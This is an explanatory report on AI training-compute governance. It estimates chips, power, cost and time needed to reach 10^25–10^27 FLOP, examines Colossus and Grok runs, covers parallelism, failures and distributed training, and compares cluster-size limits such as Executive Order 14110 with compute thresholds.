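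The drawback of equal counting is that an inspector who sees only the chips doesn't know which format the developer used. The theoretical minimum for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days falls from 13,000 H100s in 16-bit to 6,500 in 8-bit, so a site with 10,000 can't be ruled out on 16-bit speed alone. To rule out a run, an inspector has to assume the fastest format the developer could plausibly have used, which is 8-bit on an H100 and, since Nemotron 3 Ultra, 4-bit on a Blackwell chip.

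## How many chips reach 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP?

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 103,000 A100s, 32,500 H100s or 14,300 B200s in the standard case of 90 days, 40% utilization and dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip and format | Utilization | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 40% | 10,300 | 103,000 | 1,030,000 |
| H100 or H200, 16-bit | 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 |
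| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 1,430 | 14,300 | 143,000 |
| GB200 or GB300, 16-bit | 40% | 1,290 | 12,900 | 129,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 40% | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| H100 or H200, 8-bit | 35% | 1,860 | 18,600 | 186,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 35% | 820 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 22% | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

The B200's 16-bit row starts from NVIDIA's specification for a board of eight B200s, which is 36 petaFLOPS with sparsity:

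- 36×10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 8 chips ÷ 2 to remove sparsity = 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s per chip
- 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 9.0×10^14 FLOP/s of useful work
- 9.0×10^14 FLOP/s × 7.776×10^6 seconds = 7.0×10^21 FLOP per chip in 90 days
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 7.0×10^21 FLOP per chip = about 14,300 chips

The utilization figures in the 8-bit rows, 35% in general and 22% for Rubin, assume a dense model. Rubin's is lower because its 8-bit peak is so high. At the 17.3% utilization that DeepSeek reached with V3, 10^26 FLOP would take 37,600 H100s, more than in the standard 16-bit case.

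NVIDIA projects that pre-training DeepSeek-R1 would take four times as many B200s as Rubins, but that projection relies on 4-bit training. The table's figures are 1.8 times as many in 16-bit training and 2.4 times as many in 8-bit.

### Which input matters most

The next table keeps the total at 10^26 FLOP and changes one assumption at a time. The utilization columns use the low and high values for 16-bit training, so they don't apply to the 8-bit rows.

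| Chip and format | 30 days | 180 days | 25% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 309,000 | 51,500 | 165,000 | 82,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 97,500 | 16,300 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 42,900 | 7,100 | 22,900 | 11,400 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 38,600 | 6,400 | 20,600 | 10,300 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 24,100 | 4,000 | 12,900 | 6,400 |
| H100, 8-bit | 55,700 | 9,300 | – | – |
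| B200, 8-bit | 24,500 | 4,100 | – | – |

The chip generation has the largest effect on the number of chips needed. Switching from A100s to Rubins divides the number by 13, while extending the run from 30 days to 180 divides it by six and raising utilization from 25% to 50% halves it. An inspector on site can see which chips a developer has. Of the factors the inspector can't see, the length of the run has the largest effect, and the developer can extend it at any time by letting the job continue.

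Suppose an inspector finds 10,000 B200s. In 30 days at 25% utilization, they would do 1.5×10^25 FLOP. In 180 days, they would do 1.7×10^26 at 50% utilization, or 2.4×10^26 using 8-bit precision at 35% utilization. So the same chips could stay well below California's 10^26 threshold or more than double it.

OpenAI's GPT-4 offers a rough check on the A100 row. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) put its training compute at 2.15×10^25 FLOP, using about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 40% utilization, that total takes 22,000 A100s for 90 days or 20,000 for 100. The match is limited evidence because Patel and Nishball may have calculated the total from the hardware and duration, as Epoch AI did for its own very similar estimate.

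### Power and hardware cost

For each H100, Patel and Nishball count 700 W for the chip and another 575 W for its share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. It then adds 40% for cooling and electrical losses, or 20% at companies such as Google and Amazon that run more efficient sites. With the 40%, one H100 needs

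1,275 W × 1.14 × 1.4 = about 2.0 kW

The table below uses the same method for the other chips. NVIDIA's server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kW, and its server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kW, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026). SpaceX has disclosed a cluster of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW of server power, or 2.0 kW per chip before the two additions.

| Chip | Facility power per chip | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
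|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.3 kW | 13 MW, $250 million | 134 MW, $2.5 billion | 1,340 MW, $25 billion |
| H100 | 2.0 kW | 6.6 MW, $120 million | 66 MW, $1.2 billion | 660 MW, $12 billion |
| B200 | 2.9 kW | 4.1 MW, $76 million | 41 MW, $760 million | 410 MW, $7.6 billion |
| GB300 | 3.2 kW | 4.1 MW, $76 million | 41 MW, $760 million | 410 MW, $7.6 billion |

All of these figures are for the standard case. Training in 8-bit at 35% would lower both power and cost by 43%.

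The power figures are for peak demand and are on the high side. They assume 2.0 kW per H100, which is 2.9 times the chip's own rating, whereas comparisons between chips often roughly double the rating. Epoch AI uses a factor of 2.5 when it estimates the power needs of all AI chips sold. That factor would lower the power demand of the H100 cluster for 10^26 FLOP from 66 MW to 57 MW.

The costs cover servers and networks and are based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that goes to computing equipment). Epoch AI uses the same figure for every kind of chip because the price per watt of AI chips has hardly changed. Land, buildings and utilities add $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $570 million for the H100 cluster at 10^26 FLOP.

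Actual prices are somewhat lower. In 2025, Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a server with eight H100s at $250,000 and a rack with 72 GB200s at $3.9 million, including their share of storage and networking. At those prices, the H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP cost about $1.0 billion, and the GB200s about $700 million. The estimate for A100s is the least reliable. If the ratio of full cost to chip price is the same for A100s as for H100s, 103,000 A100s cost $1.5 billion rather than $2.5 billion.

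A single run costs far less than the cluster, which the owner can use for years. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026, and a GB200 at $1.86. At those rates, the 70 million H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $82 million, and the 28 million GB200-hours for the same work would cost $52 million. In their benchmark, Patel and Nishball estimated $29.1 million for pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, which scales to a similar amount, $77 million, at 10^26 FLOP.

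These amounts are below the $100 million cost threshold in the earlier text of New York's law. A company that owned its chips could now train a model past 10^26 FLOP without spending enough on the final run to reach that threshold.

Electricity makes up a small part of the cost. Epoch AI finds that clusters draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average during training, so 10^26 FLOP on H100s would use roughly 100 GWh. That is as much as 9,000 American households use in a year. At the 7.8 cents per kWh that Patel and Nishball assume, it would cost about $8 million.

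### From megawatts back to FLOP

Outsiders often know a data centre's power capacity before they know which chips it uses. In the standard case, one megawatt of IT power used for 90 days gives about 1.0×10^24 FLOP with A100s, 2.1×10^24 with H100s and 3.4×10^24 with B200s or GB300s. In 90 days, a site with 100 MW of IT power would reach about 10^26 FLOP with A100s and 3.4×10^26 with B200s or GB300s.

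Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power mainly from satellite images. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where analysts can count and measure the fans. A Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, analysts estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Analysts then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Permits for backup generators provide another check.

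The method can go badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The inferred number of chips is proportional to power, so if the estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true value could easily be anywhere from 7×10^25 to 1.4×10^26, even if the analyst knows the chip, the duration and the utilization.

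Small sites may go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* generally includes sites that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete. A cluster of 14,300 B200s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, needs only 29 MW. The 18 racks of GB300s needed for 10^25 FLOP would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. A cluster for 10^27 FLOP is hard to overlook because it needs about 290 MW of IT power and 1,800 racks.

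### Colossus, Grok 3 and Grok 4

The AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has built two of the best-documented training sites, both in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1, a converted factory, had its first 100,000 H100s running by September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025 and gained 30,000 Blackwell GPUs that July. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report a similar number of chips and about 300 MW. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the site's capacity and has presumably been using it since June.

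Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* relies partly on SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing, which describes the site's first cluster as "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" with 210 MW. The power figure implies that "processor" means one GPU rather than a superchip with two. It works out to 1.9 kW per processor, which fits one GPU and its share of the server. If each processor were a superchip, there would be only 0.95 kW per GPU, less than the 1.2 kW rating of the GPU alone.

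The times in this table assume that a site puts all its chips into one run at 40% utilization in 16-bit, which may be too optimistic for the largest ones:

| Site and date | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Sept 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 25 hours | 11 days | 106 days |
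| Colossus 2, Oct 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 25 hours | 11 days | 105 days |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

The chips at these sites have practically the same H100-equivalents whether measured in 8-bit or 16-bit. The first cluster at Colossus 2 is as fast as all of Colossus 1, with less than half the chips and 30% less power.

xAI used Colossus 1 to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6×10^26 and rates the estimate as high-precision, but the inputs are the available hardware, the training time and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk, its founder.

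The site's history allows a rough test of that number. In 16-bit at 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 135 days to do 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI dates the site's expansion to 200,000 chips to February, the month of Grok 3's release, and that is 168 days after its date for the first 100,000. The estimate is possible but leaves little time for anything besides the training run, unless xAI trained in 8-bit (77 days at 35% utilization) or used some of the new chips before February. A 90-day run in 16-bit on the first 100,000 chips would have done 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

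Grok 3 very probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. 100,000 H100s would have had to average less than 13% of their 16-bit peak over 90 days to stay below that total. Reflection's mixture-of-experts run averaged about 13%, so such a low figure is possible, but it would be a very poor result for a leading laboratory.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5×10^26 FLOP and lists it as the largest known training run. It separately estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, 310 GWh of electricity and $490 million. Epoch AI based the chip-hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, so an error in the Grok 3 figures would carry over to Grok 4. It says that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

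Dividing 5×10^26 FLOP by 246 million hours gives an average of 565 TFLOPS per H100. That would be 57% of the 16-bit peak, more than Patel and Nishball reached even in short benchmarks. As 29% of the 8-bit peak, it is plausible. The two estimates therefore fit together only if xAI did most of the training in 8-bit. Different assumptions about the same chip-hours lead to quite different totals:

| Assumption for 246 million H100-hours | Total FLOP |
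|---|---|
| 8-bit at 35% | 6.1×10^26 |
| 16-bit at 40% | 3.5×10^26 |
| 16-bit at 25% | 2.2×10^26 |
| 16-bit, half the hours at 40% and half in reinforcement learning at 8% | 2.1×10^26 |

The totals all lie between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest. A regulator could safely say that Grok 4 is above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it took more compute than Grok 3.

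Epoch AI calculated the $490 million in two ways. It multiplied the chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip, and it separately added the cost of electricity to the hardware's loss of value during the run. The two results agreed. The same chip-hours would come to about $290 million at SemiAnalysis' 2026 cost for a large owner.

### The largest known data centre

At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, with computing capacity equal to 1,475,000 H100s and 1,246 MW of IT power. Earlier that month, Epoch AI still ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, above it in power. If SpaceXAI has added only GB300s since June, Colossus 2 now holds about 580,000 chips.

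With all of them on one run, Colossus 2 would need the following times, compared with a site of 700,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the record holder in March:

| Site and assumption | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 H100-equivalents, 16-bit at 40% | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Colossus 2, 16-bit at 25% | 8 hours | 3 days | 32 days |
| Colossus 2, 16-bit at 40% | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |
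| Colossus 2, 8-bit at 35% | 3 hours | 27 hours | 11 days |

At these speeds, a developer could start and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP on the same day, well within the two weeks the EU allows for notifying the Commission. A run of 10^26 FLOP would finish within a weekend.

In practice, the owner is more likely to divide the site among many jobs. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. In the standard case, the site could complete 45 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once in 90 days, or four of 10^27 with some chips left over. An inspector who knows only the size of the site therefore can't tell whether anyone there has trained a model above a given threshold. The inspector would also need records of which chips worked together and for how long.

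The next largest sites by computing power are Stargate in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000 H100-equivalents), which OpenAI uses; New Carlisle (818,000); Meta's Prometheus (770,000); and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000). New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Stargate but a fifth less computing power, because it runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%), so a larger site may exist.

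The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In that time, the shortest run of 10^26 FLOP at a single site has fallen from about a month to two days. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 40% utilization in 16-bit precision, Hyperion would reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 hours and 10^27 FLOP in eight days.

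*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if growth continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Even if those chips were no faster than a GB300, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days.

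## Can a run always be shortened by adding chips or sites?

By the chip formula, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days do as much computation as 100,000 running for 10 days, which is 3.4×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilization. In practice, a skilled developer can shorten a run roughly in proportion to the number of chips added, but only up to a point, because training steps have to happen in order. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the parameters and apply the change. The next step starts from the new parameters.

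Extra chips can make each step faster or let it process more text, but they can't start later steps early. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model that finished pre-training in November 2026. The model trained on 18 trillion tokens in batches of 46.1 million, which took about 390,000 steps. A 90-day run allows about 20 seconds per step, a 10-day run about 2 seconds, and a one-day run less than a quarter of a second.

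### Four ways to divide a step

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups average their corrections to the parameters. Each group receives about two numbers per parameter in this exchange, almost regardless of how many groups there are.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must combine their partial results before the model can continue. They do this in every layer, so they need very fast links.

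Pipeline parallelism places different layers of the model on different chips, like an assembly line. It needs little communication, and newer schedules fill much of the idle time with calculations whose results no other chip needs yet.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, argue that there are only four basic ways to divide the matrix multiplications that make up most of training among chips. A single multiplication can be split along the data (data parallelism) or along the matrix (tensor parallelism), and separate multiplications can go to different chips by layer (pipeline parallelism) or by expert (expert parallelism). Large runs combine these methods. If network traffic were the only concern, a cluster with 16 times as many chips should use four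 times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much of both data and pipeline parallelism.

### When larger batches stop helping

Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, so a developer who adds chips usually wants a larger batch too. Each text gives only a rough indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more texts makes it more accurate. Beyond a certain point, known as the critical batch size, the average is already good enough and further texts add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this formula from earlier research:

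progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Suppose the 10,000 chips use a batch of the critical size, so that each step makes half of the greatest possible progress. A cluster of 100,000 chips can process a batch ten times as large in the same time, but progress per step rises only from 50% to 91% of the maximum. The larger cluster therefore needs 55 days, rather than 10, to train an equally good model, and uses 5.5 times as much compute. It still performs 3.4×10^25 FLOP in the first 10 days, all of which count toward a FLOP threshold even though many of them contribute very little to training.

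*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them let the 1-billion-parameter model reach a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

It also depends on the length of the run. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 22.91 × tokens^0.47, in which model size has little effect. For 18 trillion tokens, that gives 39 million tokens per batch, close to the 46.1 million that Marin used. The match may be partly luck, since the estimate comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. If the estimate holds, a run with 100 times as many tokens can use batches about nine times as large, but still needs 11 or 12 times as many steps.

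### Data movement and latency

Dividing a step among more chips also leaves each chip with smaller matrices. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in 8-bit in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number it reads many times, which requires matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger. Traffic between chips causes a similar problem, because each chip has less arithmetic to do while it waits for data from the others.

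Erdil, then at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a run. They asked how large a three-month run could get before utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3×10^27 FLOP | 2×10^27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3×10^28 FLOP | 2×10^29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2×10^28 FLOP | 7×10^28 FLOP |
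| H100, with fast NVLink connections between all chips | 4×10^29 FLOP | 7×10^29 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 5×10^31 FLOP | 1×10^32 FLOP |

The H100's ceiling for dense models is slightly below the A100's because Nvidia tripled the arithmetic speed of a server but only doubled its network speed. These figures are rough because the simulator ignores chip failures, and small changes in its assumptions can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

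A run of 2×10^28 FLOP would take 6.5 million H100s in the standard case, so data movement is no obstacle to a 90-day run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. It matters more for short runs, because the ceiling grows with the square of the duration in the formula behind the estimate. The shortest efficient run on H100s is therefore about 2 days for 10^25 FLOP, 6 days for 10^26 and 20 days for 10^27, however many chips the developer owns.

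Those times assume batches of 4 million tokens, which now looks low. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The shortest possible time is inversely proportional to the batch size, so Marin's batches would reduce the six days for 10^26 FLOP to about 13 hours.

Latency, the delay before a calculation or message starts, sets a minimum run time that adding chips cannot reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. In their simplified model, each layer needs at least four multiplications in sequence, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that pace, 390,000 steps would take 23 minutes. Latency also limits a three-month run with the smaller batches to about 2×10^31 FLOP.

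Newer hardware has relaxed the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's fast links connect eight H100s in a server, but 72 GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack, and each link is twice as fast. This should give part of the 20-fold gain the table shows for connecting all H100s with fast links, although the newer chips are also faster and need more data. Larger batches have probably helped more. By the same formula, increasing the batch size from 4 million to 46.1 million tokens raises the ceiling for a dense model about 130-fold.

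### Failures

If chips fail independently, a cluster's expected time between failures is that of a single chip divided by the number of chips. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had one unexpected stop per 50,000 H100-hours. The table applies that rate to the 70 million H100-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP. It assumes 40% utilization while the chips are training and a 10-minute pause after each stop, about as long as Reflection typically needed to resume its run.

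| H100s | Time between stops | Days of training | Days lost to restarts | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 183 | 10 | 95% |
| 32,500 | 1.5 hours | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 29 | 10 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The run stops about 1,400 times in every row, because the number of failures depends on total chip-hours, not the number of chips. The restarts take 10 days in total, so adding chips can't make the run shorter than that. The time lost is somewhat larger, because each stop also erases the work done since the last saved copy.

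Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in two days if nothing broke, but at Meta's failure rate the run would take about six days. It would use 28 million GB300-hours, with 560 stops and nearly four days of restarts. Reflection's GB300s were less reliable than Meta's H100s, with one recovery per 31,000 chip-hours.

Other estimates agree with the figure for 100,000 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network links alone would cause a failure in less than half an hour, even if each link lasts five years on average. But there is little evidence from very large jobs. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Meta checked its projections against real jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, so the row for 300,000 extrapolates far beyond the data.

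Developers can reduce the failure rate. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the rate by a factor of 3.3 for a model trained on 6,144 H100s, by identifying faulty machines and leaving them out of the next attempt. The same improvement would cut the 10 days of restarts to three. Parts that become slow without failing are harder to find, and they can delay thousands of steps.

Linking chips in larger groups eases communication but increases the capacity lost when a chip fails. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) considers a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs that splits matrices across groups of 64. If 0.1% of the GPUs fail, each in a different group, and the software can't use incomplete groups, the cluster loses 6% of its capacity.

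### Training across buildings and regions

Chips in different buildings can train one model in the ordinary way, synchronizing after every step. The result is the same as training on one site, but the links between buildings are slower. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several.

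Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, where connections are fastest. It uses pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. Data parallelism tolerates slow links because the chips can send corrections for one layer while still calculating those for the next. About 11% of all traffic passes between buildings, where 99% of messages still arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

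This arrangement suits dense models best. In a mixture-of-experts model with many experts, the corrections for all the parameters are so large that pipeline parallelism can work better between buildings. In tests and simulations, Li and colleagues found configurations that trained up to 65% faster than Meta's own. Meta now wants to connect regions that may be more than 200 km apart, because no single location can supply enough power for the largest jobs.

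Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 TPUs held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronized within and between sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

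Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a run on a much larger network, using 10 GW across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible. That would power about 3 million GB300 chips, which could do 2.4×10^28 FLOP in the standard case.

### Synchronizing less often

Ordinary data parallelism doesn't work over household internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days to synchronize after each step, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

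DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the number of exchanges between sites. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps, sometimes as many as 500, without contacting the others. The sites then calculate how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange and average these changes. A second training rule uses the average to update the shared model, and the sites continue from there. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic falls 500-fold. The result isn't identical to that of ordinary training, because the copies diverge between exchanges.

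The original DiLoCo method still sends the whole model at once, and training pauses during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments, synchronizes them at different times and continues training during the transfers.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also removes the need for all sites to keep pace. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A failure stops only one group, which later catches up with the others. The researchers simulated the share of cluster capacity that goes into useful training if each chip fails once a year, nearly six times as often as Meta's H100s:

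| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, which stops completely after a failure | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| One group, which continues without the failed part | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Eight decoupled groups | 98% | 96% | 88% |

Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization.

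### How much efficiency is lost

Research that Epoch AI cites found that going from one site to eight lowers performance as much as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this penalty keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site. Nobody has measured the penalty at that scale.

Google's results look better. Gemma 4 models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% across a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. But benchmark scores are noisy, and a compute loss of 1.5 times might change them by only a point or so. The published comparisons also stop at 9 billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow and beats ordinary data parallelism in some settings, so the loss for runs at the thresholds could be smaller than 1.5 times.

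Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines can generate attempts at tasks without contacting each other. They can also use a copy of the model that is two to five steps out of date, which leaves time to send them the new parameters. The AI company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines.

### The largest published run over the internet

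Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest globally distributed pre-training run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/20 of 10^25 and 1/210 of 10^26.

Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them probably with the minimum of eight B200s. They trained separately for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then exchanged their changes in compressed form. From every 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 146 times less data than sending everything in 32 bits. Participants kept the unsent values and added them to their later changes, so small changes that persisted were eventually sent.

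Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, the share was 82% with a model a seventh of the size. These are shares of time, not of peak speed. Covenant-72B scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, despite training on little more than half as many tokens. Differences in the training data make it hard to say how much the method itself reduced performance.

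In the standard case, 10^26 FLOP takes 14,300 B200s, or about 1,790 participants with eight chips each. Extending Epoch AI's estimate to that many participants suggests they would need roughly 4.3×10^26 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at one site. If the same chips were split among eight data centres, 1.5×10^26 FLOP would be enough.

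## How do limits on cluster size compare with limits on training compute?

Some rules and draft agreements limit the speed of a cluster, or the number of chips in it, alongside the total compute of a run. A speed limit doesn't put any total out of reach, because a slow cluster can do any number of operations if its owner leaves it running. It only sets how long that takes, whatever type of chip the cluster uses. At 40% utilization, with speed measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the limits that governments and researchers have suggested work out as follows:

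| Speed limit | H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 16 H100s (1.6×10^16 FLOP/s) | 16 | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

Epoch AI assumes that a chip lasts three to six years, so the limit practically rules out any single-cluster run listed in the table at 7.9 years or more.

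The two kinds of limit serve different purposes. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use total FLOP as a stand-in for what a model might be able to do, and FLOP/s as a sign of what a site could train. They considered adding memory speed and network bandwidth, but thought both too complex and variable to serve as a trigger. Limits on total compute also depend on monitoring the hardware, and monitors can use a speed limit to decide which chips to watch. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists as an advantage of FLOP thresholds that outsiders can check them by monitoring chips.

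### The reporting line of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required owners to report any cluster with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network of over 100 Gbit/s. The theoretical maximum is the peak speed, so utilization did not affect whether an owner had to report.

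A cluster at this threshold takes 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the order required developers to report a model. The cluster rule therefore gave the government early notice of sites that could reach that level within about a month, but not of slower ones. A developer who trained for 90 days on 32,500 H100s would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Two linked data centres with 60,000 H100s each would also have fallen outside the cluster rule, even if they had trained one model together. Ansari thinks the order showed that cloud companies can report such clusters in practice, but nobody tested whether the reports would stay accurate if a company wanted to hide something.

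The order didn't say which number format to use, as DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out at the time. This is how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second at dense peak speed:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
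| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

Measuring speed in 8-bit rather than 16-bit halves the number of H100s needed to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. The choice would have mattered for xAI's Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, while the order was still in force. Those chips come to 9.89×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit, about 1% below the threshold, and to nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit. The 8-bit speed fits the words "theoretical maximum" better. The speed with sparsity might fit better still, and using it would lower the number needed to about 25,000 H100s.

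The gap is wider with newer chips. If a government brought back the same wording today, an owner could have almost nine times as many Rubins without reporting them under the 16-bit reading as under the 4-bit reading.

### Do the two limits in each proposal fit together?

How the two limits compare depends on how long the largest allowed cluster would take to reach the limit on training compute. If it would take a few days, the limit on cluster size gives little protection. If it would take many years, a developer with one cluster will never get near the compute limit, which then matters only for developers who combine several clusters.

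| Source of the limits | Speed limit | Total limit | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
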